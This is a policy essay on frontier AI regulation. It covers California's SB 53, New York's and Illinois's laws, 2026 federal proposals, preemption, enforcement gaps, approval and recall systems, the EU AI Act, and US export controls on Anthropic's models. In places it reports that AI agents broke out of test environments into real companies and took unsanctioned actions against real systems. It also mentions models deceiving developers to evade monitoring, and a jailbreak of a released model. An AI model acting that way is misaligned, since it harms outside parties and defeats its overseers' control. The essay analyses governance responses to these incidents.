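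### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025. It covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later stages such as fine-tuning. A company can therefore work out before training whether it will be covered. Most of the law's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

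The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

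Each large developer must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, its use of outside assessors, the protection of its model weights and the risks from its internal use of its models. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

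SB 53 turns the voluntary promises that companies were already making into legal duties, because a developer that violates its own framework breaks the law. But developers still write those promises themselves, and according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, they must say whether and how they manage these risks but don't have to meet any particular standard. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

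Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is so narrow that the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 may have fallen outside it. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deadline also starts only at discovery, and OpenAI's engineers saw signs of trouble in May that they did not understand until July.

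Only California's attorney general can sue to enforce these duties, for at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of the minimum annual revenue of a "large" developer. The attorney general may learn of violations from employees, whom the law protects from retaliation if they report a serious danger. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, although other California laws protect some disclosures by their colleagues. SB 53 does not allow the state to stop a model's training or release.

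Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether developers comply and must rely on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends this restraint, arguing that a disclosure-based law leaves room for experimentation and lets legislators write later rules around risks that have actually appeared.

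Ziosi and colleagues (2026) offer a related defense of SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 gives them evidence for the next law. Both defenses depend on the state learning of serious incidents, so the law's most damaging flaw is its narrow definition of an incident. Legislatures also need evidence from near misses that injure nobody.

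California is already considering a stronger law. On November 18, Newsom's office announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that state officials and outside experts had recommended baseline standards set by the state, independent testing from training onward and wider incident reporting. They also want the state to have emergency shutdown powers and authority to limit recursive self-improvement. The legislature would have to pass most of these measures. According to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers.

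### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The two laws differ mainly in timing and enforcement. New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. New York is also creating a permanent office to oversee large developers within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

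Illinois has joined them with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), groups their requirements under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer can meet much of the first two duties under all three laws by publishing one document on its website. The rules for incident reports differ more, but a company that prepares for the shortest deadline will usually meet the longer ones too. Complying with all three laws therefore takes less than three times the work of complying with one, though more than one attorney general can take action against a developer that fails to comply.

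### The federal proposals of 2026

Members of Congress drafted several AI bills in 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first major draft on June 4. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page text, the Great American AI Act, which includes audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about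 the dangers of advanced AI.

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation in June, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) appears to be a markup of it. The central duty in the framework the paper examines is a mandatory test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, before each release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. It also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers to assess, government-run assessment might be faster than building a private industry of assessors from nothing.

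ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would give developers the least control over the standard they must meet. It would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would still write their own frameworks, but a federal regulator would set the minimum each must meet. The regulator could raise the minimum in later cycles but could not accept a lower margin of safety than before. Government examiners would judge whether each framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development or use of a model for 72 hours, and for longer if they went to court.

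ARI's proposal also addresses who bears the burden of proof. Each framework would have to include conditions for stopping development or deployment. If the regulator and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would halt until they resolved the dispute. This would make delay expensive for the developer, but it would also give a stubborn regulator considerable leverage.

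ARI's plan would create a separate reporting system for automated research, modeled on the filings that public companies make to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Every quarter, developers would disclose figures such as the share of computing power they devote to autonomous AI research and the share of the results that a person has checked. They would report any major change within four business days. Regulators could then see whether research was speeding up too fast for their rules to keep up. The filings would be confidential, but summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight would be public.

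Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. It includes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the outline, testers assigned by the government would also check models before release or broad internal use, and developers would be liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries (Kornbluh, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, 2026).

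Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wants to treat AI more like nuclear material or dangerous germs. His plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would give federal agencies and national laboratories six months to publish a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards required at each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers and review safeguards while models are being built, but the plan does not explicitly give them power to stop anything. Kornbluh credits Kelly with making companies liable if they knowingly hide serious risks, but the plan applies that penalty to military and intelligence AI, so it might not cover consumer chatbots.

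The last of these proposals came from the head of the AI developer Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that goes well beyond disclosure, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and some control over the pace of frontier development. Anthropic had also drafted a bill in October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, it would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model.

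| Proposal | Main duties of developers | Checks and consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft (June) | Address and disclose catastrophic risks | Audits twice a year |
| June blueprint, apparently OpenAI's | Submit models for federal testing before release | Testers cannot block release |
| ARI blueprint (August) | Meet federal minimum standards; report on automated research | Government examiners, penalties, temporary emergency orders |
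| SAFE AI Act outline (November) | Maintain safety frameworks; report incidents | Government-assigned testers, civil penalties, emergency orders, liability |
| Kelly framework | Apply the safeguards for each model's hazard level | Federal examiners inside companies; civil liability in defense work |
| Amodei's principles (November) | Assess risks; accept auditors and embedded evaluators; limit the speed of AI-led research | Existing liability for negligence remains |

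None of these proposals was law at the beginning of December. The SAFE AI Act did not yet have a full text, and its sponsors were still asking for comments. Another House measure, H.R. 9925, had a bill number by July, when Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarized a Reuters report.

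Control of Congress changes in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new majority will choose the committee chairs, who largely decide which bills get hearings and votes, and it can summon executives and officials to testify. It will also have more influence over the budgets of bodies such as CAISI.

The new majority still cannot legislate alone. President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. Most bills also need 60 votes to pass the Senate. That favors proposals with Republican sponsors, such as the SAFE AI Act. The other likely route is to attach some of these duties to a bill the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defense authorization.

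### One national rule or a floor

The hardest question in these negotiations has been preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws on the same subject. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, responds to principles for frontier AI from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. He argues that a federal framework would help consumers and industry only if it replaced state rules. He says experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state laws is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

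There is also a democratic argument for this. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so if California required approval before training, its legislators would be deciding for people in other states who never voted for them. In SB 53, California applies similar reasoning to its cities and counties, barring them from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

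Supporters of a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed, worry about what the national rule would contain. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, ARI (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards. The SAFE AI Act would set a floor, and Maloy says it would leave room for Utah to write its own safeguards. Support for state authority therefore does not follow party lines neatly.

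Developers have also changed position on this question. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for "surgical" preemption. States would lose authority over the specific safety functions that a federal law covered, but could still regulate areas like child safety and consumer protection. By November, Amodei wanted any federal bill to be "primarily" a floor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but his division between federal and state authority is almost the opposite of Anthropic's June plan. He sees room for a national rule on content labels, deepfakes and child safety. He would preempt state rules on frontier models only in the narrowest way, if at all, because he thinks states must be free to respond as the danger changes.

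Mowshowitz has the better argument on frontier risks, at least for now. The existing state laws overlap so much that complying with all of them is a small burden for developers, while a federal bar could freeze state law for years while AI changes completely. The three-year bar in the Obernolte–Trahan draft would probably block the stronger law that California is now preparing. The case for a federal bar would be stronger if states began to require approvals or order shutdowns under different rules, because a developer could then face contradictory orders about the same model.

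ARI's blueprint offers a compromise in which a developer that met a federal duty would automatically satisfy a state duty, but only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. SB 53 already works this way for incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule that is equivalent or stricter, and a developer can then choose to follow that rule instead. This avoids duplicate paperwork without lowering the standard. But somebody has to decide which of two rules is more protective, and developers and states will take their disagreements to court.

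### What legislators know and how rules age

A member of Congress who wants to compare these proposals has few neutral people to ask. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* describes a legislature that depends on industry lobbyists, the executive branch and a small group of outside experts, some less independent than others. Congress once had its own scientific advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. Senators Ben Ray Luján and Thom Tillis, a Democrat and a Republican, have proposed reviving it. A revived office would help members judge lobbyists' claims, but it would still need access to models and internal records, which developers can withhold unless the law requires them to share.

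Developers influence the law that would govern them, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for it. Ignoring what they know would be foolish. ARI would give them input on standards and leave the decision to the regulator. But companies and governments draw on the same few experts. Of the people who wrote *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic and another now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, while one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves do not discredit their work on SB 53, and the state needs such people, but they mean legislators will struggle to find experts with no past or future job at a developer.

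Rules also become outdated. ARI warns that compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, because better algorithms may let developers match today's strongest models with less of it. SB 53 requires release reports only for frontier models, so a developer would not have to publish one for a powerful model trained with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature still has to pass them, and a new generation of models can arrive in less than a year.

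ARI would let its regulator change the threshold directly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. That would be quicker, but developers might not know until after training whether the law covered them. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That deadline would force legislators to reconsider rules that no longer make sense. It would also make expiry the status quo that Tsebelis's veto players defend, so an opponent who controlled just one house of Congress could end the law by not renewing it.

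### When the executive will not enforce the law

These duties have little effect if nobody enforces them. Asterisk borrows the idea of graceful degradation from engineering, where a machine is designed to keep working after one part fails, as an airplane can land with a dead engine. American AI policy has rarely been this resilient. President Biden relied heavily on an executive order, which Trump rescinded in his first week. A statute is harder to undo, but an administration can still weaken enforcement by declining to investigate, leaving posts empty or requesting a tiny budget.

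The June framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined is especially vulnerable to this. CAISI, which the administration has since renamed, has about $10 million a year, according to Kornbluh, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. An administration that disliked mandatory testing could leave CAISI too small to finish on time, and developers could then release their models. If release required a completed test, keeping CAISI that small would hold up every model, including safe ones, so developers would have a strong reason to lobby for a bigger budget.

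The standard approach used to be to give the job to an independent agency. Kornbluh points out that the Supreme Court has since allowed the president to fire the heads of most such agencies at will, and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. She therefore proposes that Congress write specific, mandatory duties into the statute, with deadlines for the agency and rules that take effect automatically if it misses one. She would also give the agency its own source of funding.

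One word can determine whether a law creates a duty or a permission. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services "shall" review the incident reports that developers file, but it "may" pass them on to the legislature. A court could order officials to review the reports if they failed to do so, but officials are free never to pass them on.

Kornbluh would also increase the number of enforcers. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, as they do for children's online privacy, and citizens could sue, as they can under environmental laws. Unlike adding veto points, this would let any one enforcer act, so a single unwilling official could no longer protect a developer. The risk is that the most aggressive enforcer would determine how strictly the rules are enforced, just as the most optimistic developer determines whether an AI system is released in the unilateralist's curse.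 Enforcers would still have to persuade a judge, however, so a bad lawsuit would be less dangerous than a bad release.

Citizen suits would probably be the weakest of these remedies for frontier AI. Federal courts generally require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury, which is hard when the complaint is that a developer has put everyone at slightly greater risk. Citizens would also need to know what had happened, but California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the state's annual summary will be anonymous. An attorney general could demand documents, but few attorneys general have staff who could interpret them.

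Asterisk suggests that Congress fund a network of technical experts, based at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to help state attorneys general, state regulators and courts. The FTC already employs technologists and works with the states. But if the president can remove its commissioners, it is an odd choice for a service meant to keep working under a hostile president. Asterisk wants the statute to protect the network, and a university or an association of states might be a safer base. It also concedes that the plan would probably need a Democratic president and at least one Democratic chamber of Congress, because Republicans tend to see stronger enforcement as a path to overreach. A change in control of Congress will not be enough while Trump is in office.

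The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a more promising example and has support from both parties. It would protect employees who report AI security flaws, violations of federal law or a failure to respond to a specific danger, even if their employer had broken no law. An employee who faced retaliation would complain first to the Department of Labor. If the department did not decide within 180 days, the employee could go straight to a federal court. A hostile department could still rush out a poor decision before then, but it would have to put its reasons on the record. The employee could also wait up to six months to reach a judge, and by then the developer might have released the model in question and trained the next one.

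## Agencies that can block or withdraw a model

An employee who reports a danger, or an attorney general who sues over one, often acts after the developer has released the model. Under an approval system, the developer cannot release the model until an agency consents, which makes the agency a veto point and puts the burden of proof on the developer. The agency can also withdraw its consent later.

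Parts of a system for blocking or withdrawing models already exist. The European Union can order a general-purpose model off its market, but developers don't need permission to release one there. In the summer of 2026, the United States government forced one developer to withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay a release, although no law had set up an approval process.

### From registration to appeal

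An agency cannot approve models it does not know about, so the process starts with registration. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a national registry of frontier models that Hadfield first proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. American law already requires companies to register cars, pesticides, medical devices and offerings of securities. An AI developer would disclose a model's number of parameters, the computing power used to train it, the amount and sources of its training data, the tests the developer had run, and what the developer knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The government would keep this information confidential and could punish incomplete or fraudulent disclosures. The developer would not have to meet any safety standard to register.

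The registry would rely on business customers to stop using a model when its registration was suspended. Businesses that buy access to a model would face penalties if they failed to check that its registration was valid, much as employers must check that a new worker may legally work. If one developer disclosed a dangerous capability that its rivals had not yet tested for, officials could suspend the registration of models that might share it, and business customers would have to stop using them. Customers' software might check a model's status each time it sent a request. Foreign developers would have to register too, or lose their American business customers.

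This would do little about a developer's use of its own models, because there is no customer to check them. Hadfield also leaves open whether a business should have to check an open-weight model that it downloads and runs internally. She treats open-weight models as too small to count as frontier models, but the best of them are now only months behind the leading systems.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which companies count as part of the AI market. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, examined drug regulation as a model for AI. It found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a clear starting point for its authority, which is when a company markets a drug. An AI regulator that covered every company developing AI for internal use would have to oversee retailers like Walmart, but one that covered only companies selling AI would miss the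 internal use that could lead to recursive self-improvement. A compute threshold avoids the first problem, though the institute objects that the danger also depends on where people use a system.

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed regulating frontier AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and promptly report safety incidents in these areas.

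Testing can cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people 19 times in ten of its evaluation runs (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). A testing agency therefore needs secure facilities as well as skilled staff, and someone should be able to stop its tests.

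Under Amodei's plan, the government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk in one of the four areas. *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines a broader system in which developers need approval before development as well as before deployment. The earlier approval matters because a developer waiting for permission to release a model could use it to build the next one. The longer the review took, the further the developer's private systems would pull ahead of anything the public could examine. But an agency cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so before development it would have to judge the developer's security, its plans and the behavior of its previous model.

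An agency can also approve a model with conditions. It might restrict the model to vetted users, require certain safeguards, or allow a limited release before a general one. Conditions reduce the downside of caution, because the people who most need the model can use it while testing continues. They also give officials a say in who gets early access, and early access is worth a great deal to a business.

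Approval cannot be final, because people keep finding new ways to misuse a model. Before releasing its Fable 5 model in 2026, Anthropic worked with the American and British governments and private testers, who spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that broadly bypasses the safeguards. It still expected that someone eventually would, so it keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. A regulator would need similar information after release. It would also need the power to recall a model, which California's advisers also want for their state, although a recall comes too late once a model's weights are public.

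Finally, the developer needs a way to appeal, and legislators have to decide whether the agency's order stays in force during the appeal. A mistaken recall left in force could cost the developer weeks of revenue and disrupt every business that relies on the model, but suspending the order could leave a dangerous model in use. A reasonable compromise would be to let an emergency order take effect at once but expire within days unless the agency justified it to an independent reviewer.

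### Lessons from aviation, medicines and nuclear power

Amodei chose aviation because aircraft are essential to the economy but can kill many people if a company designs or operates them badly. The FAA certifies each type of aircraft before airlines can fly it, and can ground the type later. In March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, it grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months. So a regulator can take a major company's most important product out of service, even when airlines around the world depend on it.

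The same case shows the danger of relying on a developer's knowledge. The FAA had approved the aircraft in 2017 and delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved in the crashes. An AI regulator would depend on developers even more. When an autopilot fails, engineers can trace the failure to code that a person wrote, but as Hadfield explains, nobody can yet trace a large model's failure through its billions of numerical steps.

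Drug regulation is the clearest example of putting the burden of proof on a company. In 1960, an American manufacturer asked the FDA to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, could not prove that it was dangerous, but she found the evidence of its safety inadequate and kept asking for more. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in countries that had allowed its sale. According to the AI Now Institute, the FDA's power comes from its control over entry to the market. The agency can also ban people from the industry for misconduct such as falsifying records, and stop suspect products at the border.

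But the FDA can ask for better evidence because scientists broadly agree on what better evidence would be. Drug companies know which risks to look for and how to run and analyze a clinical trial. Hadfield points out that AI has no comparable science. Testers improvise their methods and change them as models change, so a regulator that demanded more evidence might not be able to say what would satisfy it. Independent researchers can also buy a car or medical device and take it apart, but they cannot afford to build a frontier model to experiment on.

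Drug approval is also slow, typically taking seven to eight years in the United States and Europe, according to Amodei. By his account, AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the leading developers' code. A frontier model that went through a review as long as a drug's would be obsolete well before it reached the market. Even a 30-day review would use up a quarter of a model's time at the frontier if that time were four months. By contrast, a year of certification is a small part of the decades for which a manufacturer may sell an aircraft.

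Regulators have a well-known reason to be too cautious. Victims and the press will blame them for approving a harmful drug, but patients who die waiting for a good one seldom know that it could have saved them. An AI regulator could similarly delay a model that would have helped hospitals fix their software or scientists find treatments. But it would also face strong pressure in the other direction from developers with enormous sums at stake and politicians who worry about China, so it is hard to predict which error would be more common.

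Nuclear regulation supports the case for acting early, because a company needs a license before it builds a reactor. Kornbluh reports that Adam Hamilton, the senator-elect from Kansas, has proposed an AI agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Amodei thinks that such strict rules would be premature, but that they may become necessary if the most powerful AI systems come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft. The comparison is weakest on enforcement, because inspectors can count fuel rods and watch a reactor site, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place. The large data centers needed for training are easier to find, which is a reason to regulate training as well as release.

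Caution about nuclear power has also done harm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the first began commercial operation in 2023, more than 15 years after the application. Construction problems, rather than licensing, caused much of the delay. But where fear of nuclear accidents has kept coal plants running, the resulting air pollution has killed people. When an AI agency delays a model, it should have to count the harm that the model could have prevented.

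### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a legal system for withdrawing frontier models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission of such a model, evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer does not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

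The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the sale of a model or have the model withdrawn from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, whereas California can seek at most $1 million per violation. The developer has a right to be heard before the Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

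The Commission alone enforces these rules, so its interpretation matters. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. That is broader than California's definition, under which a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. But neither the guidelines nor the code of practice, which OpenAI and others have signed to demonstrate compliance, binds developers. A developer could challenge the Commission's interpretation in court.

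Such a challenge may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed break-ins by their agents. The Commission had already asked the companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The article also reported that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests beyond the Commission's reach.

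The exemption covers research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, because lawmakers did not want to regulate work at that stage. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the agents broke into real companies. But the act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and neither developer intended its agents to get out of the test environment. The Commission would have a stronger case if any of the models were already on sale in Europe at the time.

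If the exemption applies, the Commission could withdraw a dangerous model from sale but could do little about the tests in which its developer first lost control of it. That would be a serious gap, because tests can harm people who never chose to use the model. Lawmakers could close the gap without regulating every experiment by requiring developers to contain models securely during tests and to report promptly whenever a test affects an outside system.

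A developer that withdraws a model from Europe can still sell it elsewhere and use it internally, which also limits what Europe can achieve by controlling its own market. Schwab and colleagues summarize Anton Leicht's view that the act has faltered because of repeated delays and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. They also review a disagreement over whether European rules will affect other markets. Developers may sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, but some safety measures in the code of practice apply to the model itself, and maintaining a separate European version would be expensive. A withdrawal order would have the most influence abroad if it led a developer to fix the model for everyone.

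### The American actions of June and July 2026

The American government also acted that summer, though with much less legal authority. In April, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure such abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out using this process to create a mandatory license.

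The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several weaknesses in the order, which did not define a covered model and provided no new money. Developers could decline to take part, and the 30 days might be too short to find a model's risks. The order focused on hacking and infrastructure and left out most of the other dangers earlier federal policy had addressed.

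On June 12, ten days after the order, the government used a different power and sent Anthropic an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone worldwide.

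Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had described a possible jailbreak only verbally, and it essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws and that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. According to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, another company had found the jailbreak and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety tests. AEI adds that anonymous officials attributed the discovery to Amazon, and that weaker models available since October 2025 had the same vulnerability.

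The government began to reverse itself on June 26, when it allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called this the start of a fragile truce. The models had been unavailable to most customers for about 19 days.

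On June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It did so at the government's request, without waiting for a directive. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default." The administration cleared a broad release on July 8.

Adam Conner, of the Center for American Progress, argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. In Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*, published on October 13, Conner noted that the administration had still not released its framework for covered models, so outsiders did not know which models it applied to or who could see it. The Center for American Progress paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues at greater length that no single step amounted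 to licensing, but that together the steps let the president determine what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. The paper also argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, which made the process voluntary in name only.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer with different politics, had reached the same conclusion in June. It argued that the executive order had really created an involuntary approval system. The main counterargument, made in a Just Security analysis, is that the administration could not impose licensing without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt that lacked a plausible legal basis.

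Conner's description fits the events better. The government didn't need a licensing law because it could use export controls, and Anthropic obeyed the same day and negotiated. The best evidence is that OpenAI delayed a major release after only a request. But the system lacks most of what makes a license useful to the company that holds one. A developer that the White House cleared in July could not be sure of its position in August, whereas a licensed airline knows the rules it must follow and has grounds to appeal if it loses its license.

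The episode also shows how quickly a government can act. Within hours of receiving a letter, Anthropic disabled two models used by a vast number of people. The government acted this fast by skipping almost every other step, including a systematic test, written reasons and a way to appeal, so outsiders still cannot tell whether the government prevented an attack or interrupted businesses around the world over a minor flaw.

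### Keeping the veto from becoming political

The Cato Institute opposes approval systems, but considers the White House's even worse than most. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) expects any agency that approves models to suffer from capture, political pressure and legal uncertainty. An established regulator such as the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds, follow a known procedure and answer to Congress. The White House had no public standard for deciding when Fable was dangerous or safe again, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted. In October, Londoño added in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk.

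These fears are reasonable. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The Center for American Progress describes a president secretly letting one party's national committee use a powerful new model before an election, but not the other's. A president could also delay a company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in. No public evidence shows that either has happened, but a secret process would keep outsiders from finding out.

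Governments can also use approval to control what models output. China requires developers to register algorithms and chatbots. Hadfield notes that China's 2024 draft security standard for licensing models required a model to answer a set share of the questions in a bank "correctly." An American agency that could reject a model for unspecified reasons might use that power to demand politically convenient answers.

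The usual remedy is to define the grounds for blocking a model narrowly in law. Amodei would confine the power to his four areas of risk and add protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. That would prevent an agency from blocking a model because of the political views it expresses. It might also leave the agency powerless against a danger nobody foresaw when Congress passed the law, so lawmakers would need a quick way to add new grounds.

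Written reasons are harder to require when the danger is a secret way to attack computers. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* suggests keeping some technical details classified but publishing the criteria that expose a company to restrictions. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review their models. The tests would stay secret, which would also make it harder for developers to train models to pass them.

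The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. These rules would apply whatever legal authority the government used, which is essential because officials could otherwise avoid even a careful approval law by invoking export controls. The Atlantic Council concedes that no statute can stop a future administration from acting differently, but a clear one would give courts a standard to enforce.

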